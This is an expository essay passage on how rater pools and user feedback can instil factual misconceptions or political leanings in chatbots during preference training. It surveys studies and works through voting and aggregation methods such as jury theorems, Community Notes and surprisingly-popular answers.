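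Both studies found that users' reactions can be a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues noticed users praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused, and *WildReward* describes users complaining about correct refusals. Users could also complain about factual corrections, since these too deny them something they wanted. When Liu and colleagues trained two small models to favour praised responses and avoid criticised ones, the results were mixed, but their tests didn't measure factual accuracy separately.

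None of these studies reports how often users gave a thumbs-down to an accurate correction, or a thumbs-up to an answer that shared their misconception. A large provider could find out from its existing logs. If users rate 0.6% of answers, it would need about 65,000 relevant answers of each kind to collect 390 ratings on each, the sample size suggested earlier for an experiment. ChatGPT or Claude might produce that many on a common health question, but outside researchers have no comparable source.

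### What users know that raters don't

Users sometimes know better than any contractor whether an answer is right. They can see that the suggested code doesn't run on their computer, or that the recommended restaurant closed last month. On Scholar QA, incorrect or missing references were the second most common subject of the 383 neutral or negative comments. A scientist who asks about their own field can spot a missing paper that a general rater has never heard of.

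In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much such comments help. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by naming the wrong software library or reversing a condition. They asked AI models to improve each answer, with or without a message about the error. A small model fixed 43% of the errors without the message and 78% with it. On 1,000 real conversations, users' own complaints raised the small model's success rate from 26% to 53% and a larger model's from 70% to 89%.

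AI judges often failed to recognise the improvement. In the real conversations where only the answer written with the user's feedback addressed the complaint, the judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer that replaced users with AI judges would therefore lose some information about real faults.

The experiment doesn't show that users are usually right about facts. In the first part, the AI that planted each error also wrote the message about it, so the feedback was always accurate. In the second, an answer counted as fixed if it did what the user wanted. If a user wrote that antibiotics do cure flu, a revised answer that agreed would have counted as fixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had first used an AI to remove feedback that shouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, which left 48% of cases. This step was meant to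 remove personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan recipe, but it may also have removed some mistaken objections.

Comments like these are more useful than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone because they identify the problem. A thumbs-down on the answer about antibiotics could mean that it was wrong, too long or unwelcome. Frik and colleagues, working with eBay, studied feedback forms in 32 AI products and found that many were hard to find or used unclear terms, so users who know about an error may struggle to report it.

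Developers can use what users know without adopting their mistakes if they treat a factual complaint as a reason to check the answer. In the flu example where 60% of users hold the false belief, a checker reviewing the 18 thumbs-down on the correction would find it accurate, and the developer could leave those clicks out of the reward. If the chatbot had recommended antibiotics, 12 better-informed users would have pressed thumbs-down, and checking any one of their complaints would have exposed the error.

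## Whether trained models show traces of their raters

Feedback logs record what people clicked, but they don't show what a chatbot learned from those clicks. Raters' influence is hard to identify in the finished model because language models first learn from web text, which contains many of the same misconceptions. A chatbot that recommends antibiotics for flu could have learned this from a web forum, from the example answers it was then trained to imitate, or from raters.

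How often a finished model gives a false answer doesn't, by itself, show how ratings changed it. A model that gives the false explanation of the seasons half the time could have started at 4% and learned from the invented pool in the first section, whose ratings multiplied the odds of the false answer by 25. It could also have started at 96% and learned from better-informed raters, whose ratings divided the odds by 25, or started at 50% and learned from ratings that made no difference.

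### Opinions before and after tuning

Comparing models before and after tuning is one way to narrow this down. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date, 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They scored how closely each model's answers matched those of 60 groups of Americans, with 1 as a perfect match.

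The *base models*, which had only learned to predict text, gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people.

| Group of Americans | OpenAI base model (davinci) | OpenAI tuned model (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
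| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every group in the table less closely than the base model did, but the drop was smallest for liberals and high earners. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, whereas people within any group disagree.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the best-matched groups resembled the young, educated raters in OpenAI's InstructGPT survey. But they warned against attributing the match to those raters, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. Few of the surveyed raters were American, and the survey didn't ask about politics. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so human feedback doesn't always produce this shift. The questions asked for opinions, such as whether people approved of President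 Biden, so a model's shift towards liberal views wasn't a factual error.

### A political lean without preference data

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found a similar lean in reward models. They used an AI to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three public reward models trained on preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

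The researchers then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones, with no preference data. They used four sets of facts, including school science and claims drawn from Wikipedia, and base models of three sizes. The left-leaning statements again scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations. The earlier result could still be a trace of left-leaning raters, but the same pattern can appear without preference data.

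Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. One was that the facts included political claims, but these made up only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers had removed the ones they found before training. The other was style. For example, false statements and right-leaning ones might both use "not" more often. A simple model that used only short runs of words reproduced the pattern on one dataset but not on the other three. The researchers did not settle on a cause.

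*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests two more explanations for chatbots' left lean. Web text may skew liberal, especially in English, and it may reflect an expert consensus that matches progressive views on some issues. Expert consensus could help explain why Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained reward models favoured the left on renewable energy. It is a poorer explanation for the models' lean on labour unions, which was their strongest, because whether unions should be stronger is largely a question of values. The same models favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty.

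Some evidence suggests that the training text skews left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used AI classifiers to sort samples of the data behind several open models by political leaning. For one of them, OLMo 3, most documents at every stage were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main body of text, 6.3 to 1 in the example answers the model was trained to imitate, and 4.5 to 1 in its preference data.

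Before any tuning, the base model's stances on eight policy issues correlated at 0.92 with those in its training text. This is consistent with the lean starting in that text, but eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't establish the cause. The data from every training stage also leaned the same way on each issue, so the comparison can't distinguish between what the model learned from web pages and what it learned later.

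Even the direction of the lean depends on the test. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven public reward models to score the possible answers to 493 of the American poll questions. Their scores best matched the opinions of Southerners with less formal education. Like Fulay and colleagues, Elle tested UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results. Elle compared the spread of scores across all the answers to a question with the spread of each group's answers, whereas Fulay and colleagues checked only which of two statements scored higher. In Elle's test, a reward model that scores all the answers about equally will resemble a group whose members disagree, whatever the group's politics. Anyone who tried to infer who the raters were from these reward models would therefore reach a different conclusion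 with each test.

### The same ratings on different base models

A reward model is usually a language model that a developer has adapted to output scores, so it starts with whatever it learned from text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of that earlier learning survives. They used ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

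Different developers had trained these reward models on different data, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest early in training and narrowed over roughly the first third. With one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, it then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two at that point. The Llama and Gemma base models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they assigned to these words, so the difference existed before any human feedback.

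The same ratings can therefore produce reward models with different leanings, which makes it harder to infer raters' views from a reward model. The base model's influence could be stronger for a particular misconception. If one comparison in a thousand concerned the seasons, a dataset of 100,000 would contain only 100 on that subject, and the reward model might depend heavily on what its base model had learned. That could equally preserve the true explanation or the false one. But Christian and colleagues scored words associated with values, and their findings may not hold for facts.

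Two studies of human-like reasoning errors in AI did not vary the raters, but they show that a before-and-after comparison can easily mislead. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and attributed the new errors to that training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data between base models and found that the errors depended mostly on the base model rather than the data.

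### Which stage changes a model's stance

Some leanings seem to appear after the base model is finished. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven pairs of base and tuned models on scenarios in which two countries clashed, and measured which country each model favoured. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, but the tuned version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

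In six of the seven pairs, tuning moved the model in the direction the researchers associated with its developer's country, so that Western models became less favourable to China. A split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight. The base models may have had leanings that this test didn't reveal. Despite the title, Bladon and Bent observed no raters, and they couldn't tell whether the change came from example answers, ratings or safety training.

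*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) separated the first two by tracking several Llama and Qwen models through each stage. The researchers asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training the models to imitate example answers quickly changed their stances. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, mostly within the first tenth of that stage.

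According to the researchers, training on two standard preference datasets then changed much less, although with one dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 20 and 27 points under two of the three training methods. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually took the same stance and differed mainly in style.

To test this explanation, they generated pairs of answers with opposite stances and made two versions of the data, one that always preferred the supportive answer and one that always preferred the opposing answer. This is like comparing two rater pools that disagree about everything. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, strongly reinforced support when the model already leaned that way, but training on the opposing version moved the model only partway towards opposition. The method closest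 to the one in the first section barely moved the model in either direction at the main settings, though a weaker penalty for drifting allowed larger changes.

The same should be true of a misconception. For example, raters' beliefs about antibiotics can't influence a model if both answers in each pair say the same thing about antibiotics.

### Who taught chatbots to write "nuanced"?

People often cite chatbots' overuse of words such as "delve" as an example of raters' influence. Many companies hire raters in Africa and Asia, and some commentators have suggested that these words are more common in the English spoken there. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) identified 21 overused words in scientific writing and described human feedback as a plausible cause, but its experiment was inconclusive.

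A follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared how a base version of Llama and its tuned version continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base version. Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to choose between abstracts that contained many or few of the words the tuned version used more often. After careless participants were excluded, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices went to the abstracts with more of these words.

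With the first section's training settings, a win rate of 52.4% would multiply an answer's odds by about 2.6, so a slight preference can have a visible effect. But this doesn't explain the most extreme case, "nuanced", because the abstract with more of the favoured words won only 46.6% of the time when it included that word. Participants may have learned to recognise "nuanced" as typical of AI, which raters for earlier models would have had no reason to do.

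Juzek and Ward's experiment makes human feedback a more likely cause, but it doesn't link the words to where the raters live. They had no comparison group in Britain or the United States, and they didn't train a model on the raters' choices. People anywhere who skim an unfamiliar abstract might take such words as a sign of quality.

### The same model with different raters

To isolate the effect of a rater pool, researchers need to train copies of one base model on ratings from different pools and keep everything else the same. The formula from the first section shows why. Let $L$ be the logarithm of the odds that a model gives the false answer instead of the true one, and let $\Delta$ be the false answer's lead in reward. Then

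$$L_{\text{trained}}=L_{\text{start}}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

A finished model reveals only the left side. If two copies start out the same and learn from pools A and B, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$L_A-L_B=\frac{\Delta_A-\Delta_B}{\beta}$$

The starting model's leaning cancels out, and so does anything the reward models inherit from their shared base, provided it adds the same amount to both leads. A before-and-after comparison, by contrast, combines the effect of the ratings with that of every other change the developer made.

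Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to this design. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to questions related to gender. They then trained copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. They didn't compare models trained on American and German ratings.

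Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced answers that were about 3.5 percentage points more toxic than those from models trained on women's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points, and using White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by a similar amount. The way the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect, with keeping every rating reducing toxicity by about 8 points more than using the majority rating.

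This is the most direct evidence that a change of raters can change a model, though the experiment has weaknesses. Each participant rated only five answers and each answer had about three raters, so the groups being compared must often have judged different answers. In addition, an AI scored the trained models, and its toxicity scores may be closer to one group's judgments than another's.

Ali and colleagues tested toxicity and emotional awareness, not factual misconceptions. A factual version could use Indian and American raters and the claim that antibiotics cure flu. Suppose the false answer's win rates matched the earlier estimates for Indian graduates (63%) and American men (48%), and the base model gave that answer 25% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the copy trained on Indian ratings would give the false answer about 99% of the time, and the copy trained on American ratings about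 13%. With $\beta$ at 1, the rates would be about 36% and 24%.

Both groups should rate the same pairs of answers and take a quiz like the one proposed earlier, since a difference between the models could also come from the raters' taste in style. Researchers should then repeat the training with a second base model. If the gap between the two trained copies stayed about the same, the ratings would be the likely cause. If the gap changed a great deal, the result would depend on the base model as well as the raters.

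## Whether a more varied rater pool removes false beliefs

If a developer trained one model on equal numbers of the Indian and American ratings from the last example, instead of a separate copy on each, the false answer about antibiotics and flu would win about 55.5% of comparisons. That is the average of 63% in the Indian ratings and 48% in the American ones, so the combined ratings would favor the false answer even though the American men narrowly preferred the true one. Recruiting people from more backgrounds can remove a false belief's majority, but it can also create a majority for a belief that some of the raters would have rejected.

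### Why large groups can be wrong together

The usual argument for asking many people is the jury theorem from the first section, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose five raters judge independently which of two answers is true, and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68$$

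If five raters judge independently and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Adding more raters like these makes the majority almost certain to be wrong, whereas adding raters who are each right more than half the time would eventually make it almost certain to be right.

The independence assumption is hard to meet, because raters who never speak to each other may still have learned from the same textbooks and news reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared working conditions as common causes that make people's votes correlate. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other but doesn't remove these influences.

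In this invented example, four in five questions are ordinary, and each rater gets them right 70% of the time. The rest touch on a popular misconception, and each rater gets those right 30% of the time.

| Raters per question | Ordinary questions the majority gets right | Misconception questions the majority gets right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 70% |
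| 101 | Nearly 100% | Almost none | 80% |

As the group grows, overall accuracy rises but accuracy on the misconceptions falls sharply. A developer who checked only overall accuracy, in the last column, would conclude that more raters had helped. Overall accuracy levels off at 80% because a typical rater is more likely to be right than wrong on only 80% of the questions.

Shared influences also limit how much each extra rater adds. *Odds Law*, a paper on how groups solve problems, gives a formula for this. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between any two raters' votes, then the split among $n$ raters is only as steady as the split among

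$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about nine, and *Odds Law* (2026) shows that no number of them is worth more than ten. More varied raters should have less correlated votes, which makes the result steadier. But a steady result can still be wrong.

### When different mistakes cancel out

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, is known for an identity that seems to promise more. Suppose $n$ people guess a number whose true value is $\theta$. If $s_i$ is each person's guess and $c$ is the average guess, then

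$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average person's squared error minus the diversity of the guesses. The table shows why more diversity doesn't necessarily mean less error, using two people's guesses of immigrants' share of the US population, which is 15%.

| Guesses | Average guess | Average squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
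|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 35% | 30% | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 5% and 55% | 30% | 850 | 625 | 225 |
| 5% and 25% | 15% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The second pair is 25 times as diverse as the first but no more accurate, because its individual guesses are worse. The third pair gets the answer exactly right because one person guesses too low and the other too high by the same amount. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example in which diversity more than triples and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold. Romaniega criticises Page for telling a lecture audience that badly wrong crowds must consist of like-minded people, but acknowledges that Page stated the point correctly in a book.

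For a choice between a true and a false answer, diversity can't change on its own at all. Count a vote for the true answer as 1 and a vote for the false one as 0, and let $b$ be the share who vote for the false one. The identity becomes

$$b^2=b-b(1-b)$$

The diversity term, $b(1-b)$, depends only on the share of people who are wrong. If that share rises from 20% to 45%, diversity rises from 0.16 to about 0.25, but the crowd's error also rises, from 0.04 to about 0.20. Adding new raters therefore helps against a misconception only if they are less likely to hold it than the old ones.

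### Mixing two pools

The next table combines two invented rater pools half and half. It uses the same assumptions and training settings as the first section's example.

| Misconception | Share of first pool holding it | Share of second pool holding it | Share of mixture holding it | Comparisons the false answer wins | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common only in the first pool | 70% | 20% | 45% | 46% | 6% |
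| Common only in the second pool | 20% | 70% | 45% | 46% | 6% |
| Common in both | 70% | 60% | 65% | 62% | 98% |
| Nearly universal in the first pool | 90% | 20% | 55% | 54% | 62% |

A mixed pool rewards neither of the first two misconceptions, though each pool alone would have rewarded one of them. Mixing hardly helps with the third, because both pools make the same mistake. Pessimistic errors about global trends probably belong with the third, because surveys find them in nearly every country.

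In the last row, the second pool alone would have chosen the false answer in only 26% of comparisons, and a model trained on its ratings would almost never have given that answer. Adding the first pool turns a correct majority into a wrong one. The true answer would keep its majority if the first pool supplied less than about 43% of the raters. But a developer could only choose that proportion deliberately by knowing which answer was true, and then it wouldn't need raters to decide. No single proportion works for every misconception, either. If 20% of the first pool and 90% of the second held another false belief, the first pool would have to supply more than 57% of the raters for the true answer to win a majority.

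These results also depend on both pools judging the same questions. If Hindi speakers rate all the Hindi answers and Americans all the English ones, the dataset is varied, but neither group's ratings counter the other's misconceptions.

### Politically balanced crowds

The best-known evidence for varied lay raters comes from a fact-checking study, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), which used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. The 1,128 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk each judged the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening lines alone, while three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The researchers then simulated crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

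The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When participants could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight participants correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 participants, the correlation was 0.66. This comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings. After a standard correction, the estimated correlation between the crowd of 22 and a single fact-checker is about 0.57.

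When most fact-checkers had called one article true but not another, a crowd of 26 laypeople rated the first higher 86% of the time. That figure was at least 90% when the fact-checkers had been unanimous and at most 78% when they had disagreed. Each judgment took about 36 seconds, and ten cost roughly $0.90. This is good evidence that cheap lay judgments contain useful information, even though individual participants were often wrong.

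The study by Allen and colleagues is weaker evidence that political variety produced the crowds' accuracy. Crowds made up only of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as balanced crowds did. Balance mainly protected the ratings from accusations of political bias. However, Allen and colleagues cite other research in which balanced groups did better than uniform ones. They also warn that their method relies on the two American parties being about the same size, and that elsewhere a majority might outvote a minority that was right.

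Most of these articles also reported recent events, so few people would have held false beliefs about them since childhood. People's errors about such events are more likely to be in different directions. An average over 207 articles is therefore weak evidence of how well people would judge a claim such as antibiotics curing flu, where errors would mostly be in the same direction.

### Agreement across viewpoints

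A developer could require opposing groups of raters to agree instead of averaging their ratings. Community Notes works this way on the social network X. Users write corrections that appear beneath misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful or not. An early version recommended a note once 84% of its ratings were favourable, which a coordinated group could exploit. In March 2022 X, then called Twitter, announced that a note would need approval from people with different points of view, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

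The system infers those points of view from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how it predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous user $u$ is. The values $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The system decides whether to publish a note based on $i_n$, the note's appeal beyond what viewpoint and generosity explain. A note that one side rates helpful and the other rates unhelpful gets a large $f_n$ and a modest $i_n$, so it stays hidden even if the first side has far more members.

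Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter, tested the method on representative samples of the site's users. People of different political affiliations found the notes it selected more helpful than those chosen by a method that ignored viewpoint. Readers who saw the notes were less likely to agree with the misleading claims or share the posts.

A similar rule for chatbot ratings would accept an answer only if most raters in each pool preferred it. In the table above, the misconception held by 90% of one pool and 20% of the other would then produce no verdict instead of a wrong one, and the developer could look up the answer. The two misconceptions that mixing the pools had corrected would also produce no verdict. The one held by 70% and 60% would still be accepted, because most raters in both pools prefer it. Requiring left and right to agree gives little protection against mistakes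 unrelated to politics, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive.

The rule also blocks accurate corrections when one side rejects them. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that a claim can be checkable and still too contentious for the system to act on. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X had published about 11% of notes in data from June 2026. It also found a second division among raters, separate from left and right, which it interprets as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those least affected by this second division and 11.7% of those most affected. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but corrections about vaccines could easily divide raters in this way.

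Notes also need raters from both sides, and smaller language communities may not have enough of them. The problem is worse for preference data, because often only one rater judges each pair of answers. A rule that requires agreement between groups can't apply until at least one person from each group has judged the same pair.

### Surprisingly popular answers

A vote can sometimes reveal the truth even when most voters are wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of others would say yes. Most people said yes, though the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected almost everyone to agree with them. Those who said no mostly knew they were in the minority. The share of yes votes was therefore lower than people predicted, which made "no" the *surprisingly popular*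 answer.

Choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Weighting votes by confidence did not correct the majority's wrong answer to the Philadelphia question, because people who were wrong felt about as sure as those who were right.

The same method could correct the invented pool in which 60% believe that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons. Suppose believers expect 85% of people to share their view, and the others expect 70% to hold it. The average prediction is 79%, above the actual 60%, so the tilt of the Earth's axis is surprisingly popular. Now suppose believers expect 70% to agree with them, while the others assume that almost everyone learned about the tilt at school and expect only 20% to choose distance. The average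 prediction falls to 50%, so distance, the false answer, becomes surprisingly popular.

The method thus works best when people who know the truth also know that it is not widely known. That seems more likely for an odd fact about a state capital than for antibiotics. Someone who knows that antibiotics don't treat flu may never have met anyone who admitted to believing that they do. Prelec and colleagues reduced errors by only 14% on general knowledge, compared with 48% on state capitals. Participants in the general knowledge study mostly predicted that answers would split fairly evenly, so their predictions gave the method little information.

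A developer would also need several raters for each pair and an extra question for every rating. The method can fail when the available evidence misleads everyone. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives a counterexample with three possible answers in which the most surprisingly popular one is false. This counterexample matters less for a choice between two responses than for a ranking of four or more.

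### Reliable raters, specialists and separate questions

Instead of varying the pool, a developer can give more weight to raters who have proved reliable. If raters judge independently and one of them is right with probability $p$, the best weight for that person's vote is

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one of the first kind outvotes four of the second. These five people would reach the right answer about 79% of the time with equal votes and 90% with weighted votes. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) likewise find that when a group is not a random sample, a simple average of its judgments isn't always wise, but some rule for combining them always is.

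It is hard to measure $p$ for a particular misconception because, as with the screening tests described earlier, a rater's general skill is a poor guide to whether they hold it. A 20-question test would measure the accuracy of someone who is right 70% of the time only to within about 20 percentage points, and few of its questions would concern any one subject. Measuring reliability by agreement with other raters would make the results worse on a popular misconception, because it would give extra weight to the people who hold it.

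Allen and colleagues found only small benefits from choosing better raters. Crowds of 26 drawn from the half of participants who knew more about politics, or who did better on reflection puzzles, were not significantly more accurate than ordinary balanced crowds. But these selected crowds needed only about half as many people to agree with the fact-checkers as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Weighting raters by reliability may help more when few people judge each answer, as in most preference data. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how reliable a rater's choice is likely to be. In a test where raters were likely to make mistakes, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy.

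Sending a question to a specialist who knows the subject can work better than varying the rater pool or weighting its ratings. If 5% of physicians believed that antibiotics cure flu, and physicians followed their beliefs 90% of the time, the false answer would win 14% of comparisons. No number of lay raters from a pool with 60% believers could match that. But the health surveys showed that false claims often appear in conversations that nobody would send to a physician. A developer could use software to extract factual claims from the replies in those conversations, as Arena does for its leaderboard, and send only the claims to specialists.

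Coyne recommends separating the judgments more generally, with different raters, instructions and ways of combining votes for each quality a developer wants to measure. One person might judge which reply is more pleasant to read, while another checks whether the claims in each are true. Using different people matters because a poor general impression makes raters mark accurate answers as less factual, as Hosking and colleagues found.

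Asking about truth separately makes raters' mistakes easier to repair, though it doesn't correct a rater who sincerely believes something false. A developer who discovers that raters were wrong about antibiotics can change the accuracy labels and keep the raters' judgments of tone and clarity. If each record contains only an overall preference, nobody can tell which part of it came from the false belief. Coyne acknowledges that separate measurements cost more and that someone must still decide how much each should count. If a developer lets warmth outweigh accuracy, it will reward friendly answers that are false, even if the specialists did their work well.

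### Variety as a way of giving people a say

On questions of value, unlike questions of fact, a representative pool of raters has some claim to decide the answer. Differences between raters are part of what the developer wants to learn, which is why Zhang and colleagues sought both varied raters and varied responses.

Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains many kinds of people, from a representative one, which contains them in roughly the same proportions as the population. A representative pool matters most when raters act on the public's behalf. Diversity can help with some facts, because people in a particular situation may know about harms that outsiders overlook. For example, a wheelchair user is more likely than other raters to notice that a recommended walking route includes stairs.

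A rater pool that represents the public also reproduces its factual mistakes. If 64% of raters thought antibiotics treat colds and flu, as in WHO's survey, and all raters chose the answer that matched their own belief 90% of the time, they would choose the false answer in about 61% of comparisons, and training on their ratings would teach the chatbot to give bad medical advice.

Many questions involve both facts and values. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that the public should have a say in whether a chatbot takes a position. For an answer about rent control, economists could check the claims about construction, and a representative panel could judge whether the answer gave tenants' concerns enough weight.

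### Experts' shared errors

Experts also share causes of error. They read the same journals, learn the same methods and may repeat the same outdated advice. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to estimate the prices of artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel had only a 10% chance. Each professional leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare, and counting their votes counted that shared knowledge repeatedly.

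Fact-checkers often disagree. Allen and colleagues hired three, who all gave the same verdict on only 49% of articles. Their discussions during a trial round showed that their disagreements were reasoned rather than careless. With only one specialist, such disagreement would go unnoticed, and even a panel could miss an error that all its members share.

Experts can be wrong, which is a reason to check their ratings but doesn't make lay raters a better choice. The public often learns false beliefs from experts and holds them for longer. For example, most American adults still believe the old medical advice that it is always important to finish a course of antibiotics, so a lay majority would be unlikely to correct a panel of doctors on that point.

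Variety among specialists is more promising than variety among people who don't know the subject. A microbiologist, a family doctor and a pharmacist have different training and read different research, so they are less likely to make the same mistake, and each is still likely to be right. If a developer also asks them to cite evidence for their verdicts and keeps the citations, it can find every rating that relied on a study that later proved wrong.
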